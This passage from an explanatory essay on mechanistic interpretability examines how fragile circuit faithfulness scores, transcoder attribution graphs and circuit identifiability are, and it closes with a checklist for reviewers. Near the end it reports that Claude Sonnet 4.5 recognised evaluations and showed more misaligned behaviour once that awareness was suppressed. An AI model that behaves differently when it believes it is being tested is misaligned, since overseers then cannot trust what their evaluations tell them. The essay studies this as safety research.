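| What replaces the outside head's output | Lead of "yen" | Share of the full lead |
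|---|---|---|
| Its average over other currency questions | 5 | 100% |
| Zero | 3 | 60% |
| Its output when the question asks for Kyoto's language | 1 | 20% |

All of these scores are correct. The average leaves the currency signal in place, so the first test measures only whether the circuit can pick the right currency. The other two also measure whether it can identify that the answer should be a currency.

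*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) found this sensitivity in real circuits. It compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. The John-and-Mary circuit's score of 87% came from replacing whole heads with averages, except at the token positions that the circuit specifies. Replacing individual connections instead raised the median score well above 100%, which is a problem because the circuit is a claim about connections at particular positions. Ignoring the positions lowered the scores, and so did using activations from single prompts instead of averages. Some combinations of these choices gave scores below 0%.

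The score even depends on whether we average before or after dividing. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 100%, even though the circuit differs from the model on both prompts. Averaging the two percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%. Scores on individual John-and-Mary prompts varied widely, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent.

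The percentage a circuit recovers also depends on the baseline. Arora and colleagues subtracted the model's score with every neuron set to its average value before calculating their percentage. If the full model scores 5, the circuit 4 and the fully averaged model 2, the circuit recovers 80% of the total score but only 67% of the part above the baseline.

Even when we know the program a model implements, its circuit can depend on the ablation used to define it. Tracr compiles a written program into a small transformer. One such program reports what share of the characters so far are "x", and one of its heads reads only position information from the input. Positions are the same for every prompt, so swapping in activations from another prompt leaves this information intact, while setting the activations to zero destroys it. The connection from the input to that head therefore belongs to the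 circuit if activations are zeroed, but not if they are swapped. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation to define the correct circuit and to search for it, all three automatic methods they tested recovered it perfectly. So a faithfulness score is meaningful only relative to the ablation used and the task that the ablation implies.

### When the replacement model takes a different route

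Attribution graphs raise a further problem, because they describe a replacement model whose trained features may compute the right outputs in a different way. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, showed this with a layer that outputs the absolute value of each of its inputs. A transcoder normally learned the correct solution, with one feature for positive and one for negative values of each input. Olah then made one particular input $p$, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere, appear repeatedly in the transcoder's training data. The transcoder developed a feature just for that input:

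$$y \mathrel{+}= p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and $\lambda$ and $b$ are learned numbers. The original layer has no such memory. But the correct solution needs three active features for $p$ and the memorised one needs only one, so the penalty on active features favours memorising.

The two mechanisms give the same output on $p$ but different outputs when the input changes. Suppose $\lambda$ is 1 and $b$ is 2, and someone lowers the first input from 1 to 0.5. The original layer then outputs 0.5, 1 and 1 in the first three places, while the memorised feature outputs 0.5 in all three, as if each output depended on all three inputs.

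This suggests penalising the transcoder when its outputs respond to small changes in the input differently than the original layer's outputs do. In the toy model, the penalty removed the memorised feature, although some other features remained slightly distorted. Olah calls the work very preliminary and doubts that a perfect match is desirable in real models, where superposition probably blurs these responses.

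#### Cross-layer transcoders and skipped steps

An ordinary transcoder has limited room to diverge because it has to match the model's output one layer at a time. A cross-layer transcoder has more freedom, since a feature in an early layer can write directly to later ones. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* (February 2026) shows how this can remove a step. The researchers set the weights of a two-layer network by hand to compute

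$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d)$$

where each input is 1 or −1, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer computes the two XORs, and the second checks whether both are true.

A cross-layer transcoder reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Instead, it learned a lookup table of four first-layer features, each of which detected one input combination that makes the whole expression true and wrote the outputs of both layers at once. The transcoder's graph has no connection between the layers, but in the original network the second layer depends on the first layer's results, and cutting the connection breaks the computation.

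The training objective favours this shortcut. Suppose the faithful solution needs two active features, each with an output vector of length 1, and the penalty is proportional to length. The penalised lengths add up to 2. If one feature writes both outputs, the penalty applies to the two vectors concatenated, whose length is $\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.41$. Some versions of the training penalise only the number of active features, so the second output adds no penalty.

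The same pressure can make a latent-state route look direct. In the Dallas example, a "Dallas" feature could write the Texas information to the middle layers and the "Austin" information to the later ones. The graph would then show an arrow to Austin from Dallas but not from Texas, even if the model had looked up Austin from Texas. A missing intermediate step is therefore weak evidence of a direct route. An intermediate step that appears is more credible, because the penalty favours leaving it out. The shortcut that Lindsey and colleagues found in Haiku's graph might be partly a product of the transcoder.

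Evidence that this happens in real language models is suggestive but indirect. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while single-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the contribution to the top answer came from the first two layers in cross-layer graphs, but it was spread evenly across layers in single-layer graphs. The cross-layer transcoder also had not learned some abstract features that responded to varied prompts and could steer the model. No one knows the true circuits in these models, so the comparison can't show how often a graph is wrong.

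I think an explanation of a route should match the model's intermediate steps as well as its outputs, because the route determines what happens when someone changes an intermediate value. One reader argued that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. The response was that two programs can multiply every pair of numbers correctly by different methods. A researcher can check for a skipped step by redrawing the graph with single-layer transcoders, or by swapping the suspected intermediate along a direction found another way, such as with the J-lens.

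### Interventions that cannot fail

Researchers usually guard against these problems by intervening on the original model, but some interventions would confirm the graph whatever the model did. An edge is the source's activation multiplied by a connection strength, so a feature with activation 4 and connection strength 0.5 has an edge of 2.0. If a researcher sets the activation to −4 while holding attention and all other features before the target fixed, the target's input must fall by 4.0, because the experiment repeats the multiplication that produced the edge. This can reveal a programming error, but it can't show whether the original model uses the connection.

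The interventions on Haiku were partly of this kind, but the model's answer could have contradicted the graph. The change in its answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento" is therefore much better evidence than the weakening of a feature next to the suppressed one.

It helps to write down, before running an intervention, which result would count against the claim. If no result would, the intervention only tests whether the software works. Even when the intervention could have produced evidence against the claim, its result may be uninformative if random changes of the same size produce it too.

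The successful cases also deserve less weight because they were selected. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those explanations covered only a small part of the mechanism. Several groups have since rebuilt the method for open models, and Neuronpedia, a platform for sharing interpretability results, reports that they reproduced many of the original findings. This makes it unlikely that the findings depend on one company's code or model. The replications are weaker evidence against errors in the method itself, because in those that use cross-layer transcoders, training still rewards skipping steps.

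### Several explanations can pass the same tests

More than one circuit can pass every test. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and assumptions allow only one value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether circuit explanations are identifiable, using networks small enough to check every candidate.

One network computed XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons. It contained 85 circuits that reproduced its answers perfectly. These circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

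One neuron can have two interpretations. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are off, 0.5 when one is on, and 1 when both are on. The neuron computes OR if a researcher counts anything above 0.25 as "on", and AND if the cut-off is 0.75. Later parts of the explanation can often be adjusted to fit either choice.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that behaved like its intermediate values under intervention. They tried only two algorithms on the XOR network, and both fitted perfectly, in 159 places altogether. So causal tests don't guarantee a unique answer either.

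In further experiments, widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. This gives some hope for language models, which have to use the same weights for many tasks. XOR also has only four input combinations, so reproducing its answers is an easy test. But the problem remained in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, where the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits for their part of the task.

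Some of this variety is harmless. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that an interpretation depends on the chosen level of detail, so one circuit can have several correct descriptions. For example, "Dallas leads to Austin" conflicts with "Dallas leads to Texas, which leads to Austin" only if the first means that the model has no Texas step, rather than just leaving it out. Méloux and colleagues counted only explanations that compete at the same level of detail.

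Whether an explanation needs to be unique is also debatable. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which give the same predictions. If an explanation predicts a model's behaviour and helps people control it, its users may not mind that another would do equally well. This argument holds for two circuits that differ only in which of two redundant heads they include, but not for a direct and a latent-state explanation of "yen", which predict different answers when Poland replaces Japan.

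### Stricter tests

#### Formal hypothesis tests

Since almost any circuit looks good against a weak enough comparison, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, proposed fixed statistical tests. Three of them describe an ideal circuit:

- **Equivalence:** on a random prompt, the circuit is about as likely to do better than the model as to do worse. If $s$ is the score on a prompt, the condition is $\left|P\big(s(C) > s(M)\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| < 0.1$.
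- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains is statistically unrelated to that of the full model.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection does more damage than removing one that is presumably useless. To get useless connections for comparison, the researchers add random paths to the circuit.

They applied the tests to six published circuits:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
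|---|---|---|---|
| Two programs compiled with Tracr | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction, in a small transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing Python documentation, in a small transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| John and Mary, in GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year, in GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two circuits in GPT-2 small that failed were still more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. But they were larger than necessary. Removing about 20% of the connections from the John-and-Mary circuit and about half from the other had little effect on faithfulness.

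Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test found no significant evidence against the circuit, and a test with few prompts is less likely to find any. The equivalence test also ignores the size of the differences between the circuit and the model, so a circuit that doubles the model's lead on half the prompts and eliminates it on the other half would pass.

Two looser tests compare the circuit with random circuits of a chosen size, either by running each one alone or by removing it from the model. When Shi and colleagues replaced activations with those from contrast prompts, removing either GPT-2 circuit did more damage than replacing the whole model's activations. This anomaly disappeared when they used zeros instead. They conclude that damage from removal is not enough to judge a circuit.

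#### Varying the inputs and the method

A second approach is to triangulate, or check whether the claim holds across different inputs and methods. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) suggests calling a feature meaningful only if it responds to interventions or stays the same across domains. It also suggests checking whether different methods agree, which is easier to establish than whether any of them is correct.

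Checking a circuit means testing it on prompts other than those used to find it. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, one John-and-Mary circuit had a faithfulness score of −0.12 on the name order used to find it and 0.20 on the other order, so a score from one template alone would have summarized the circuit poorly.

Repeating the search also shows how stable a circuit is. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that circuits varied considerably under nearly every source of variability it examined. It recommends bootstrapping, which means repeating the search on random resamples of the prompts and reporting how much the result changes. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest keeping only the connections selected in more than half of the searches. This would give a more stable circuit, but it could drop both of two interchangeable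 connections if each appears in fewer than half.

#### Models with a known answer

Compiled programs, hand-set networks and models trained to use a particular rule let researchers test whether a method can detect a route that is known to be there. These tests are most useful when the model contains the kind of route the claim is about. Before reporting that a model has no latent state, for example, a researcher could run the same method on a small model that must compute one. If the method doesn't find that state, its failure to find one in another model is little evidence that none exists. Success in a toy model is only a minimum requirement, since large models have more redundancy and superposition.

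### How a classification can confirm itself

Labels such as "latent state" and "gate" are risky because they influence what a researcher looks for. Someone who swaps Poland for Japan without first predicting the result can find a label for whatever comes out. They can read "złoty" as a sign of a latent state, "yen" as a direct route, "won" as a candidate set and "unknown" as a closed gate. The experiment can show that the classification itself is unsuitable only if the researcher commits to one label beforehand and accepts "none of these" as a possible outcome.

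Grouping features by hand creates a similar problem. Suppose a researcher selects five features because removing each one lowers the logit of "Austin", and then calls them the "Texas" group. Removing all five will probably lower the logit too, but this does not show that the group represents Texas. It is better to group features by the texts that activate them, without looking at their effects, and then compare the group with random groups of similar strength. The swap to California also tested what the group represents.

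Hand-picked examples can mislead even if every experiment is sound. If a method gives a clear graph for 10 of 40 prompts and a paper shows only those 10, readers see none of the 30 failures. The clear cases are also likely to fit the categories the researchers had in mind, so the published examples can make those categories look more natural than they are.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much an analyst's choices can affect a conclusion. This matters for the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems reach decisions. Mahale varied seven analytic choices for the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2 small, using only settings from published implementations. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a written statement, so no one could adjust the wording to fit the result. Of 15,840 combinations of settings, 7,561 produced a statement.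 When two of these statements were compared, they differed 73.2% of the time.

Part of this disagreement was about the size of the circuit. When size was held fixed and left out of the statement, disagreement fell to 27.1%. This is much better, but two competent analysts with the same model and tool could still often reach different conclusions. The result covers one small model and one task, and a rule for writing regulatory statements may divide circuits differently from the labels used here. But the result does show that fixing the labels in advance is not enough if the analyst can choose the settings afterwards.

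### How research teams weigh this work

Partly because of difficulties like these, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team moved in 2025 from complete reverse-engineering to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the team was disappointed by the progress of more ambitious work, including its own. Its reasons for the change include self-repair, which obscures the results of interventions, and persistent errors in trained features. The team now judges projects by "proxy tasks", measurable problems that stand in for a larger safety goal.

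The team's main example is a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's alignment evaluations found no misaligned behaviour, but the model often recognised that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a vector for this awareness from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They found this effect without knowing the circuit behind it. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

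Google DeepMind describes reverse-engineering as one bet among several, not as work that should stop, and credits sparse autoencoders with discovering unexpected things, such as representations of familiar entities. A proxy task can also test understanding if a proposed mechanism implies a prediction that an intervention could refute. Many of the better experiments on routes would meet that standard.

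Anthropic's team announced its own turn towards near-term safety work in its priorities update of December 3, 2026. Lindsey wrote there that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. Translating internal activity into text has been easier, and Anthropic already uses such tools in its production monitors, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

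There is still a good case for continuing circuit work. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that the field is finding increasingly simple circuits that are also rigorously faithful, and that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to find out what is going on. In the discussion of Google DeepMind's post, one commenter objected that people can rarely predict how a major scientific discovery will be used, so choosing projects by expected impact may steer researchers away from the most important ones. Others replied that most progress comes from small improvements.

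I think the strongest reason is that some practical questions are about routes. A vector can change a behaviour without showing whether the model computed an answer or memorised it, and the two may fail on different inputs. Answering these questions requires only a few well-tested claims about the steps that matter, not a complete account of the model. Establishing those claims is a more realistic goal than the one both teams have moved away from.

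### A checklist for authors and reviewers

1. **Claim:** Does the paper state the route, the model, the kinds of prompt and the level of detail, and say which result would refute it?
2. **Selection:** How many prompts did the researchers try, and how did they choose the ones they show?
3. **Labels:** Did they name and group the features before seeing the effects, and could "none of these" have been the result?
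4. **Ablation:** What replaced the missing activations, and does the conclusion survive another reasonable choice?
5. **Scores:** Are there results for individual prompts, for completeness and for random circuits, as well as an average for faithfulness?
6. **Interventions:** Did the original model recompute the outcome, or did the method guarantee it?
7. **Skipped steps:** If the route looks direct, did the researchers look for an intermediate result with a second method?
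8. **Rivals:** Do repeated searches give the same circuit, and does it work on new wordings?
9. **Negative results:** Can the method find this kind of route in a model that is known to use it?
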